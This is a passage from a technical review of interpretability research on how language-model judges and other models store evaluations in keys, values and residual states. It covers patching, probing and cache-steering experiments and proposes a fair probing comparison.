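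Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching to find where in the network a judge forms its verdict, which decoding a preference at the last token doesn't show. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders, copied the last token's residual state from one run into the other, and ran the remaining layers. In the median judge, the verdict began to flip when the patch was made 58% of the way through the network, while the logit lens first showed the final verdict at 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching began to flip the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first showed it.

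The two depths can differ because the lens skips the remaining layers, while a patched state still passes through them. A middle layer can therefore contain information that determines the verdict in a form the lens can't yet decode. The figure of 0.58 is approximate, since the researchers tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. It also doesn't predict how well a probe will do, since judges whose verdicts could be changed at earlier layers did not gain more from probing. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, the verdict formed much later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth.

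Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the components involved. They posed the same judgements in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No". The tasks were grammar, logical consistency, similarity of sentences, sentiment and helpfulness. They paired prompts with opposite correct answers and estimated how much each connection in the network contributes to the difference in the rating. For a connection from the value of token $i$ to a head output at token $j$, the estimate is

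$$a_{ji}\,\big(v_i^{\text{clean}} - v_i^{\text{corrupted}}\big) \cdot \nabla z_j,$$

up to a sign, where $\nabla z_j$ measures how the expected rating responds to small changes in the head output. This approximates the effect of patching the value. The attention weight $a_{ji}$ stays fixed, so the estimate omits any effect that a changed key has on attention.

In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in the rating. Feldhus and colleagues use the name Latent Evaluator for the part that both formats share, which lies mostly in the middle and late layers. Combined over three tasks, it contains a total of 26 feed-forward blocks and only 4 attention heads across the five models. Three of these heads are in the last three layers of Gemma 3 12B. Other late heads matter for only one of the two formats.

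Disrupting the shared part destroys the model's judgements. It also damages factual knowledge, but usually less than removing a random set of equal size does. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on medical questions fell from 78% to 48% when the shared part was disrupted, and to 20% after random removal. Gemma 3 12B is an exception, since its accuracy fell from 79% to 18% when the shared part was disrupted, but only to 56% after random removal.

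The evidence that the evaluator is independent of the format is strong for Qwen2.5 7B and mixed for the other four models. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by taking the evaluator's activations from a prompt that had produced a top rating and inserting them into a prompt that would normally produce "No". In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed the answer in 66% of cases for sentiment and at least 99% for the other tasks. The other models were much less consistent. In Gemma 3 27B, it worked 97% of the time for sentence similarity and at most 5% of the time for the other tasks. The researchers mostly attribute these failures to the late components that turn a judgement into a particular label. They acknowledge that the evaluator itself might depend on the format in those cases. Another of their results also suggests this, since a steering direction taken from the yes-or-no format failed to raise ratings.

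The same paper comes closest in this literature to reading an evaluation from attention values. The researchers used a direction fitted to the model's own ratings to extract one number from the output of a single attention head at the rating token. They compared this number with two alternatives by rank correlation with human labels.

| Dataset | One number from a head output | Trained probe on residual state | Model's expected rating |
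|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.82–0.86 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.77–0.91 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.78–0.89 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Preferred answers | 0.30–0.54 | 0.29–0.49 | 0.24–0.54 |

The ranges cover five models. The head output does surprisingly well for a single number fitted without human labels, except to the extent that the model's ratings agree with them. As with any probe on a head output, the information could lie mainly in the attention weights, and the researchers did not score the individual values. For Yelp reviews, the model's expected rating (the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings) beats both internal readings in every model.

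### Layers and tokens where keys and values could hold a verdict

Nobody has yet read the keys and values of these judges, so we can only infer what they contain. The attention equations limit where a verdict could be, because each layer computes its keys and values from the residual state that the previous layer outputs.

Patching at the last token of a comparison prompt starts to change the verdict at about 0.58 of the model's depth. In a judge with 32 layers, that is around layer 19, so the token's keys and values could contain the preference from about layer 20. Rubric scores form at 0.9 to 1.0 of the depth, so only about the last three layers could have keys and values that contain them, and a score that forms in the final layer is too late to be cached. Even when a preference or score forms early enough, the value matrices might discard the direction that represents it. Preserving that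 direction has little use if the reply ends with the verdict, because no later token will read the cache.

The last token of the prompt is the same whichever answer comes first, so information about the answers must reach it through attention, from the keys and values of earlier tokens. By 0.58 of the network's depth, enough has usually arrived to settle a comparison. The values in roughly the first half of the network must therefore carry evidence about the answers, though they may not encode which is better. In the inflation example, they might record that one answer has a single sentence and the other has eight paragraphs, and a feed-forward block at the last token might then compute which one follows the instruction. The large share of feed-forward blocks in the Latent Evaluator is consistent with this. But feed-forward blocks also run at the answer tokens, and the published comparison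 of components doesn't distinguish between token positions, so the evaluation could begin at the answer tokens.

A result from Li and colleagues suggests that evaluative information is spread over the prompt. In two small models, probes predicted how informative a solution was better from the average of all tokens' residual states than from the last token's state. However, informativeness was judged by whether the essential steps were present, so a probe might do well by estimating how many steps a solution contains.

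Because of the causal mask, only the second answer in a comparison and the text after it can contain a preference between the two. When a model judges a single text, the text's keys and values can depend on the criterion only if the prompt states the criterion first. Feldhus and colleagues put the question after the text, but Haldar and colleagues put the criterion first, so the tokens of a summary could already contain a judgement of its coherence or fluency. The end of the summary is the most promising place in the cache to look for that judgement, because by then the model has processed the criterion, the article (for every criterion except fluency) and the whole summary.

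## Experiments that change keys or values to see whether the model uses them

A probe may decode information that the model does not use to produce its output. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which objects move into and out of numbered boxes. Probes decoded a tag well at the token for a box's number, but changing the tag at that token did not change the model's answers.

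### Patching, zeroing and shifting

Researchers can patch a key or value with one from another text, set it to zero, or shift it by adding a vector. Keys and values respond differently. If the attention weights stay fixed and the value of token $j$ changes from $v_j$ to $v'_j$, the head output at token $i$ changes by exactly

$$a_{ij}\,(v'_j - v_j).$$

If instead the key changes by a small amount $\delta$ and the values stay the same, the score changes by $q_i \cdot \delta / \sqrt{d}$, and the head output changes by approximately

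$$a_{ij}\,\frac{q_i \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{d}}\,(v_j - z_i).$$

Changing a key has little effect if the change doesn't alter the key's dot product with the query, or if the token's value is close to what the head already outputs.

Patching a residual state is less specific than patching a key or value, because it changes the token's query, key and value in every later layer. The patching experiments on judge models changed residual states. Changing only a value still alters later residual states, and therefore later queries and keys. To isolate the effect of the values, researchers can reuse the attention weights from the original run, which they call freezing the attention pattern.

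*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value to zero in every head of a layer, leaves the queries and keys alone, and measures how far another token's state moves by the end of that layer. Removing the token would also redistribute attention among the others and confuse the result. The tests used BERT and two similar models on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" determines the form of the hidden verb "do". Value Zeroing gave the decisive word more weight than the other measures of how tokens mix did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Value Zeroing's scores also had the highest rank correlation with the effect of deleting a word from the input, but it was only 0.26, or 0.31 after fine-tuning.

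Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. BERT adds a learned constant to every value, but a model that added the same constant after the attention step instead would produce the same outputs. Zeroing a value would remove its constant in BERT but not in the other model. Replacing the value with its average over a dataset avoids this problem.

### Sentiment in the values of a comma

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report the closest test of a stored evaluation. They wrote short mood stories about two people, one who "hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible" and one who loves and joins them. Both are invited to a gala, and the prompt ends with, for example, "John feels very". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "excited" minus its score for "nervous" before the softmax.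 They used Pythia-2.8b, the smallest model they found that could do the task.

Several important heads attended from the repeated name and from "feels" mainly to the comma after "John hates parties". To find out what information those heads received, Tigges and colleagues froze the attention pattern and replaced values with those from a story in which the two people's preferences were swapped.

| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
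|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Words before the comma, with the comma's original values kept | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The comma's own values therefore matter about as much as those of all the words before it. The two partial effects add up to the full effect, which suggests that the words and the comma make separate contributions. The experiment doesn't test the keys, because the frozen attention pattern keeps them from having any effect.

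The table doesn't define its percentages. In another of the paper's experiments, the logit difference drops by 75% and the verdict changes in 97% of cases, which only makes sense if 50% is neutral and 100% is a complete switch to the opposite verdict. If the table uses the same scale, replacing the whole phrase usually reversed the prediction, but replacing only the comma usually did not. Some of the remaining effect may come from the second half of the sentence ("and avoids them"), whose values the researchers didn't replace.

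The model also relied more on punctuation when the preference was further back. In another version of the stories, each preference ended in a full stop, followed by varying amounts of irrelevant text. With no irrelevant text, replacing the full stops' values had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the preceding words' values. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

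### Does the comma hold sentiment?

In the mood stories, the comma might store only the word "hates", so Tigges and colleagues also looked for a direction in the residual state that represents sentiment in general. They used five methods to fit it on adjectives in artificial film reviews. One took the difference between the average states for positive and negative adjectives. Another, distributed alignment search, trained the direction so that patching along it would change the model's output. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

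They then tested the direction on real one-sentence film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, keeping only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

| Change to the residual states | Drop in logit difference | Drop in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 38 |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 18 |
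| Replace each comma's whole state with the average comma | 17% | 19 |
| Remove random directions at every token | under 1% | under 1 |

The paper's summary emphasises that commas account for nearly half of the lost accuracy (18 of 38 points). They account for only a quarter of the effect on logit difference (18% of 71%).

Erasing the comma's whole state did no more damage than erasing only the sentiment direction, so almost everything the model uses commas for in this task seems to lie along that direction. This is good evidence that the commas hold an evaluation rather than particular words, since real reviews express opinions in many different ways. But the erasure changed residual states, so it affected the commas' keys as well as their values, and only the experiment with artificial stories isolates the values.

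### Other models and other kinds of information

Later work suggests that the importance of punctuation depends on the model. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on short logic problems. In a typical problem, the model is told that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, and must decide whether Harry is round. In each layer, the researchers set the residual states of full stops and question marks to zero, and in a second experiment they zeroed those of all other tokens. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

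Even the GPT-2 result is weaker than it looks. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers, but in the paper's example it is also the last token of the prompt. If GPT-2 produces its answer there, the answer has to reach that token by the last layers whether or not punctuation has any special role. The full stops are a better test, and they were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. When Chauhan and colleagues patched the first full stop with one from another problem, GPT-2 and DeepSeek were most likely to adopt the other problem's fact at layer 4, while Gemma hardly responded.

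Two other studies offer indirect support. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that models do consistently worse when punctuation and common function words are removed, although removing them changes the input as well as where the model can store information. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) combined a prompt's internal vectors using learned weights. The largest weight usually went to a content word, and in about 10% of cases to the final punctuation mark.

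A language model may not store updated information before a question requires it. Tang and colleagues trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's residual state at the last token of the prompt. The probes were almost 90% accurate at detecting whether an object was in the box named in the question (chance is about 50%), but less than 30% accurate at locating objects across all the boxes (chance is about 12%). Probes also could not recover a box's updated contents from the model's representations of the sentences that described the changes. The model apparently collects the relevant facts only once it reaches the question. Judgements that combine many statements, such as whether an argument is consistent, might work the same way, in which case the cached vectors for the argument would contain the evidence but not the judgement.

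### Lookbacks: one part to find, another to retrieve

In the mood stories, the model has to find the right person's comma before it can use the sentiment there. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can do such a search. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to answer questions such as what Carla believes the cup contains.

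In their account of Llama 3 70B Instruct, this takes four steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It copies the marks of the character and container to the token for the drink, next to the drink's own mark.
3. The question brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the final token. They match the marks stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves the mark "second drink".
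4. The model uses "second drink" to find the token "coffee" again, and this time retrieves the word itself.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The pointer is the information at the final token, and it produces the query. The address is the matching information at the earlier token, and it produces the key. The payload is the information the model retrieves, and it travels in the value. The same information can change roles between steps. For example, "second drink" is the payload in step 3 and the pointer in step 4.

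The most convincing experiment tests whether the final token's residual state contains the payload (the word for the answer) or only a pointer to it (the mark "first drink"). It copied that state into the original story from a second story, in which Carla's cup comes first and contains tea. If the state contained the payload, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the pointer, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer". Patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea". Since "beer" is not the right answer in either story, a stored reference is by far the best explanation for the earlier layers. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model could answer correctly.

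Another experiment shows that the pointer and address have to match. The researchers added a sentence about whether one character can see the other, and patched in states from a story where the answer was different. Patching that sentence changed the model's answer in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither patch changed the answer alone, but both together did. This would be expected if both sets of tokens contain copies of the same identifier, because changing only one copy prevents the match.

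These roles correspond closely to queries, keys and values, but all the interventions change residual states or selected directions within them. For example, when Prakash and colleagues swapped the states of the two drink tokens, they moved the address and payload together. A direct test would change the keys and values separately. Swapping only the keys of "beer" and "coffee" in the heads that perform step 4 should make the model look up the wrong drink and answer "beer". Replacing only their values with those from a story about tea should make it answer "tea".

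If evaluations are stored in the same way, a key at John's comma mainly needs to identify John, and the value needs to contain his dislike of parties. A sentiment probe on the keys might then fail even though the model depends on those keys to find the sentiment.

### Adding vectors to the cache

Shifting vectors shows what a model can respond to, even if it doesn't normally store anything similar. The method that steers head outputs towards truth shifts them throughout generation. To get small models to write out their reasoning, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) instead change the cache once, at a single token near the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer (*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*).

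To find the vectors, they compared prompts whose solved examples included reasoning with prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They averaged the differences between the two kinds of prompt in the last token's keys and values. With $S^k_l$ and $S^v_l$ as these averages in layer $l$, the new cache entries are

$$K^*_l = K_l + c^k S^k_l, \qquad V^*_l = V_l + c^v S^v_l,$$

where $c^k$ and $c^v$ control the strength. The model then generates its answer as usual.

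This one change had a large effect on how the models wrote. The average answer from Llama 3.1 8B grew from 156 to 297 tokens. A model with 360 million parameters followed a chosen style of reasoning in 90% to 95% of answers for three styles, and in 35% and 15% for two less common ones. Accuracy changed much less. Across six models and four tests, steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 cases, often by only a point or two. It beat the standard prompt "Let's think step by step" in 13 of them. These are some of the results for two larger models:

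| Model and test | Unsteered | Prompt for reasoning | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.1% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, word problems (GSM8K) | 76.3% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard science questions (GPQA) | 40.4% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, part of MATH | 66.2% | 62.7% | 73.6% |

The method's effect comes mostly from changing the values. Belitsky and colleagues chose $c^k$ and $c^v$ separately for each combination of model and test, and $c^k$ was 0 in nearly all of them, so in those cases they changed only the values. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 1B, raising $c^k$ from 0 to 0.4 made little difference, with the best accuracy (56.4%) at 0.3. When they varied $c^v$ instead, accuracy peaked at 55.0% when $c^v$ was 6 and fell below 52% when it went above 8.

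Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, found a sharper contrast when trying to make models write more careful code by adding the differences between the caches of good and bad code samples. Adding the differences to both keys and values left only 27% of the outputs syntactically valid. Adding them to values alone kept all outputs valid at moderate strengths, and a score for careful coding rose from 0.60 to 1.93 out of 9 in Qwen3 8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 in Llama 3.1 8B. Putting the code samples in the prompt worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80. Changing only the middle third of the layers gave all of the gain in Qwen and most of it in Llama, while changing only the last third did almost nothing.

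Pustovit blames the failure with keys on rotary encoding, which rotates keys but not values. This can only be the cause if the keys come from different positions. At a shared position $j$, the rotation does no harm:

$$R^j k + \alpha\,(R^j k^+ - R^j k^-) = R^j\big(k + \alpha\,(k^+ - k^-)\big).$$

Token positions probably differ between the prompts that Belitsky and colleagues compared, because examples with reasoning make a prompt longer. Common software stores keys after rotating them by position, so the average key difference they computed may be partly noise. This could explain why leaving the keys unchanged usually worked best. Neither study tried undoing the rotation before adding the vectors. The two studies' results are good evidence that values are easier to steer, but not that keys contain less of the relevant information.

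### Translating one model's cache for another

If keys and values contain meaning in a general form, one model might be able to use another's. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, tested this by training a network called a fuser. Two models read the same question. For each layer $n$ of the model that will answer, the receiver, the fuser $F_n$ combines its cache $C_n$ with the cache $C^S_m$ from a matching layer $m$ of the other model, the sharer:

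$$C^{\text{new}}_n = C_n + F_n(C_n, C^S_m).$$

A learned gate controls which layers receive the addition. Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples and left both models unchanged. The receiver in the main tests was Qwen3 0.6B. In the comparison method, the sharer writes an analysis of the question for the receiver to read. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of multiple-choice questions.

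| Sharer | Receiver alone | Sharer alone | Text from sharer | Fused cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.0% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.0% | 32.4% | 42.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 37.0% | 2.6% | 45.8% | 48.8% |

The fused cache beats text for all three sharers, and it is faster because the sharer doesn't have to generate any text. Qwen3 4B Base scores only 2.6% alone because it often fails to follow the instructions, but its cache still helps the receiver.

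The control experiments suggest that only a small part of the gain comes from the sharer's understanding of the question moving across in its keys and values. When the sharer was a second copy of the receiver, the average was 46.4%, so about 9.5 of the 11 points gained with Qwen2.5 appear without a different model. The fuser has 478 million trainable parameters, not far short of the receiver's 596 million. Fine-tuning the receiver without a fuser reached 41.5%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Perhaps the fuser learns to make better use of information that the receiver's own cache already contains.

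A translated cache also cannot replace the original. When Fu and colleagues gave the receiver only the sharer's translated cache, accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Combining the translation with the receiver's own cache raised accuracy to 44.9%, and adding the gate raised it to 48.0%. The fuser always changed keys and values together, so the results don't show which matters more.

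A simpler experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence about what the cache of a text contains. The researchers put solved examples before a question, then deleted the examples' keys and values, keeping only the question's. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% without examples and 63.4% with the examples still in the cache. The question's own keys and values therefore contained most of the benefit of the examples. These vectors came from an ordinary run of the model on real text, with no trained translation.

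Fu and colleagues also report that fusion increases the cache's effective rank, a measure of how many directions the vectors vary in. It rose from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values. They interpret the increase as a sign of richer meaning, but adding random noise could also increase the rank.

### Unnatural states and ambiguous effects

Many of these experiments put a model into a state it would never reach by reading text. When an experiment patches the comma but not the words, the model receives "hates" from the phrase and a summary of "loves" from its comma. Pustovit's steered caches are also sums that, according to the paper, no text would produce. A model's response to such states may reveal little about how it normally works.

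Directions trained to change the output are especially prone to this problem. In Pythia-1.4b, patching along the direction found by distributed alignment search reversed 53.5% of verdicts on phrases from film reviews. Directions from the other four methods reversed between 12% and 17%, and random directions reversed 0.6%. The trained direction may be a more accurate estimate of sentiment, or it may work through a pathway that the model seldom uses. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this risk and included simpler methods as a check.

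These experiments can also miss a vector that the model uses. When researchers damage a component, later layers sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair. Changing a vector may then have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

An effect on the output also doesn't identify what the vector contains. Replacing the comma's values in a mood story would change the answer whether they held John's attitude to parties or a copy of the verb. The film reviews make the second explanation less likely, but varying the wording and the attitude separately would test it more directly. If the comma's values contain an evaluation, patching them in from "John hates missing parties", which has the original verb but implies the opposite attitude, should make the model predict "excited". Patching them in from "John can't stand parties", which expresses the original attitude without that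 verb, should leave the prediction as "nervous".

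## What a fair comparison of keys, values and residual states requires

Researchers have compared pooled values with raw residual states, and head outputs with residual states, but none of the studies discussed so far trained the same probe on the keys, the values and the normalised state of the same token. This comparison would need only one open model and a labelled dataset. We already know from the algebra that a value contains nothing that its normalised state lacks. We don't yet know whether a judgement is easier to read from keys or values than from the normalised state, and if so, whether that is due to their content or only to their smaller size.

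### Four vectors from one token

Take Qwen3-8B, whose layers have 8 key-value heads with 128 numbers each. At one layer and one token, such as the last token of a review, the study copies four vectors:

- the normalised residual state $n$ (4,096 numbers)
- the key $k = nW_K$, joined over all heads (1,024 numbers)
- the value $v = nW_V$, joined in the same way (1,024 numbers)
- a random projection $r = nG$, where $G$ is a fixed matrix of random numbers with the same shape as $W_V$ (1,024 numbers)

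A fair comparison then requires training a linear probe on each representation, using the same labelled reviews, and repeating this with training sets from about 100 labels to as many as possible. The random projection has the same number of dimensions as a value, but the language model's training has not influenced what information it keeps.

An idealised example shows why the number of labels is important. Suppose the average hostile and the average favourable review differ by a vector of length $D$, and reviews otherwise scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A simple probe takes the difference between the two averages in its training data as its direction. With $p$ numbers per vector and $N$ labels, half of each kind, its accuracy on new reviews is approximately

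$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{D^2 + 4p/N}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution below $x$. Let $D$ be 4, and suppose $W_V$ keeps 1,024 of the 4,096 directions, including the one that separates the reviews. A random projection keeps about a quarter of the squared difference, so its $D$ is 2.

| Vector | 200 labels | 2,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised state | 79% | 95% | 97% |
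| Value | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| Random projection | 66% | 79% | 84% |

With 200 labels, the value beats the state by 12 points although it contains no extra information. The state has four times as many numbers, and the probe fits noise in all of them. A researcher who stopped at 200 labels could easily mistake the gap for evidence that values contain more information.

These are the main possible outcomes of the real study:

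| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Values beat the state and the random projection with few labels, then tie with the state | The value matrix favours the judgement, so values are easier to read but add no information |
| Values tie with the random projection | Any advantage over the state comes from having fewer numbers |
| The state stays ahead however many labels there are | The value matrix discards part of the judgement, at least for a linear probe |
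| Values stay ahead of the state even with very many labels | Something is wrong with the comparison, such as a badly tuned probe |
| Values beat the random projection but keys do not | The layer favours the judgement in what it passes on, and not in what it uses to match tokens |

Most probes penalise large weights, which makes their accuracy depend on the arbitrary coordinates of each head and could distort the comparison. Rescaling each kind of vector so that it varies equally in all directions removes this dependence, and unlabelled text is enough to estimate the scales. A fair comparison also requires tuning the strength of the penalty separately for each kind of vector.

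The other problem is specific to keys, which Qwen3 models rescale to a standard size in each head before rotating them. *AnchorKV* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for rebuilding caches from residual states, includes such a step in its general formula for keys. After rescaling, a key is no longer a linear function of the normalised state, so a linear probe on keys could beat every linear probe on states even if the keys contain no more information. The study should therefore take keys before they are rescaled, or include a nonlinear probe on the state.

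### Random labels and separate sources

A powerful probe can learn a task by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probes again to predict these tags. A probe can learn them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

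| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains 0.1 points on the real task but is far better at memorising. This is a reason to use linear probes in the main comparison and to be cautious about KVClassifier, the difficulty predictor with 512 hidden units.

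Accuracy can also mislead when the probe stays the same and the vectors change. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may give higher accuracy because it makes words easier to identify. Probes on values could be more accurate than probes on keys, or the reverse, for the same reason.

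For whole reviews, the random labels need to belong to something that recurs, such as the film. The probe can then be tested on other reviews of the same films, and high accuracy means that the vectors reveal which film a review is about. If every review gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new reviews better than chance, so the test only checks the procedure for leaks.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to the original control task is a lookup table that memorises each word's tag, which makes the task a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. That dependence is a problem for rating probes, but it is useful here because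 all four vectors get the same kind of probe, and the study needs to measure how easily a probe can identify the film from each one.

Selectivity alone cannot show whether a vector genuinely encodes a property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents it as the way to tell. If length predicted the real labels, a probe that detected only a review's length would look highly selective, because length would barely predict the random label given to each film. Regression on surface features controls for length. To guard against cues that nobody thought to measure, the main test should use films, reviewers and websites that don't occur in the training data. For machine-written text, it should also hold out all text from some systems.

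### Probes shaped like an attention head

An ordinary probe on keys may succeed by using information that no attention head can use, such as a shift shared by every key in a review. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose giving a probe the same form as the component it stands in for, so that it measures how much information that component could extract.

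One study trained a probe with the form of an attention head, fitting its query and key matrices so that each word would attend to the word it depends on grammatically. An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its grammatical tree. The probe could extract up to 28.0 of them from BERT's states, but only 23 when forced to use the same matrix for queries and keys. None of BERT's own heads produced attention that strongly resembled these trees, so although the information was available to a head of this form, whether BERT uses it remains open.

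Because that probe learned a new key matrix, it tested the residual states and not BERT's existing keys. To test existing keys for sentiment, one could keep $W_K$ fixed and train only a query $u$. Each prompt would contain a hostile and a favourable review, in random order, and training would maximise

$$\log \sum_{j \in H} \frac{\exp(u \cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(u \cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $H$ is the set of tokens in the hostile review and $l$ runs over both reviews. Any shift common to all the keys cancels, as it does in the model. For values, the equivalent is a linear probe on a head output with the model's own attention weights. Success would show that a head could use the sentiment, and patching would still have to show that the model does.

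### Correctness probes on new datasets

Testing probes on another dataset is a stricter test than holding out films or questions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on residual states to predict whether the model's own answer is correct. It trained them only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, then tested them on questions from HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

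Three small models answered 20,000 training questions, up to 32 times each. The researchers appended either "True" or "False" to every distinct answer. The probe reads the state at the appended word and predicts whether that word fits the answer, so the label is positive for a correct answer followed by "True" and for a wrong one followed by "False". The four combinations of correctness and appended word occur equally often, so the appended word alone doesn't predict the label. Neither does the answer's length, even if correct answers tend to be short.

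The table gives AUROCs in percent. The first two columns use this design, the first with a neural network of three hidden layers and the second with the linear probe that did best on TriviaQA. The third column uses the same kind of network to predict correctness directly at the end of the answer, without an appended word.

| Model and test | Appended word, network | Appended word, linear | Ordinary labels, network |
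|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, TriviaQA | 75.9 | 71.1 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 74.5 | 70.3 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 65.3 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 68.7 | 61.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 71.0 | 63.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 67.8 | 66.1 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, TriviaQA | 73.2 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HaluEval | 67.8 | 64.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, PopQA | 57.3 | 59.5 | 58.5 |

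Probes trained on ordinary labels do better on TriviaQA in two of the models, but the new design does better in five of the six tests on other datasets. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely on cues specific to TriviaQA. They acknowledge that the two designs also read different tokens, which might explain some of the difference.

The balanced labels protect a linear probe better than a network, because a network can combine two features that are useless separately. It could still use length, for example, by predicting a match when a short answer appears with "True" or a long answer with "False". A linear probe cannot combine features in this way, so it succeeds only if the model's state already represents the match. Bhandari and colleagues raise the possibility that their networks combine features like this, but do not test it. Although the linear results are lower, they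 are cleaner evidence that these states contain information about correctness.

Some of their other results bear on a comparison with values. In Gemma 2 2B, they reduced the state from 2,304 numbers to the 576 directions in which it varies most, a quarter of the original size, which is also the ratio of value to state in Qwen3-8B. The network kept 97% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA, 98% on HaluEval and all of it on PopQA. A value probe that only matched a state probe would therefore be unremarkable. With 128 directions, the width of a single Qwen3-8B head, the network kept 90% on TriviaQA but only 77% on PopQA, so a test on the training dataset can understate how much information a narrow vector has lost.

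Llama's linear probe reached an AUROC of 61.0 on TriviaQA when trained on the full set of 1.22 million examples, up from 55.7 with 20,000. So 20,000 labels can be too few for a fair test of a state with thousands of numbers, at least with this type of probe. In Llama and Qwen, probes trained at the appended word mostly failed when applied at the end of the answer, so even probes on the same kind of vector are comparable only at the same token.

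### What current models leave to read

The keys and values of one layer in Qwen3-8B have a combined 2,048 numbers, half as many as the state. A study that joins them needs a random projection of the state to 2,048 numbers as its control. It should also read the keys before rotation or undo the rotation. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recomputed cached keys and values from residual states in six models without error. In layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, recomputing the keys required knowing each token's position within the window.

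Most leading open models of late 2026 no longer store keys and values in this simple form. These details come from Raschka's gallery, which lists cache sizes for 16-bit numbers.

| Model (2026) | Layers with a growing cache | What the cache holds | Size per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (August) | 16 of 64 | Separate keys and values | 64 KiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (August) | 11 of 45 | Compressed vectors | 11.7 KiB |
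| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September) | 38 of 40, with sharing between layers | Compressed vectors | 3.1 KiB |
| Mistral Large 4 (October) | 72 of 72, with sharing between layers | Compressed vectors | 80.8 KiB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | 24 of 93 | Compressed vectors | 33 KiB |

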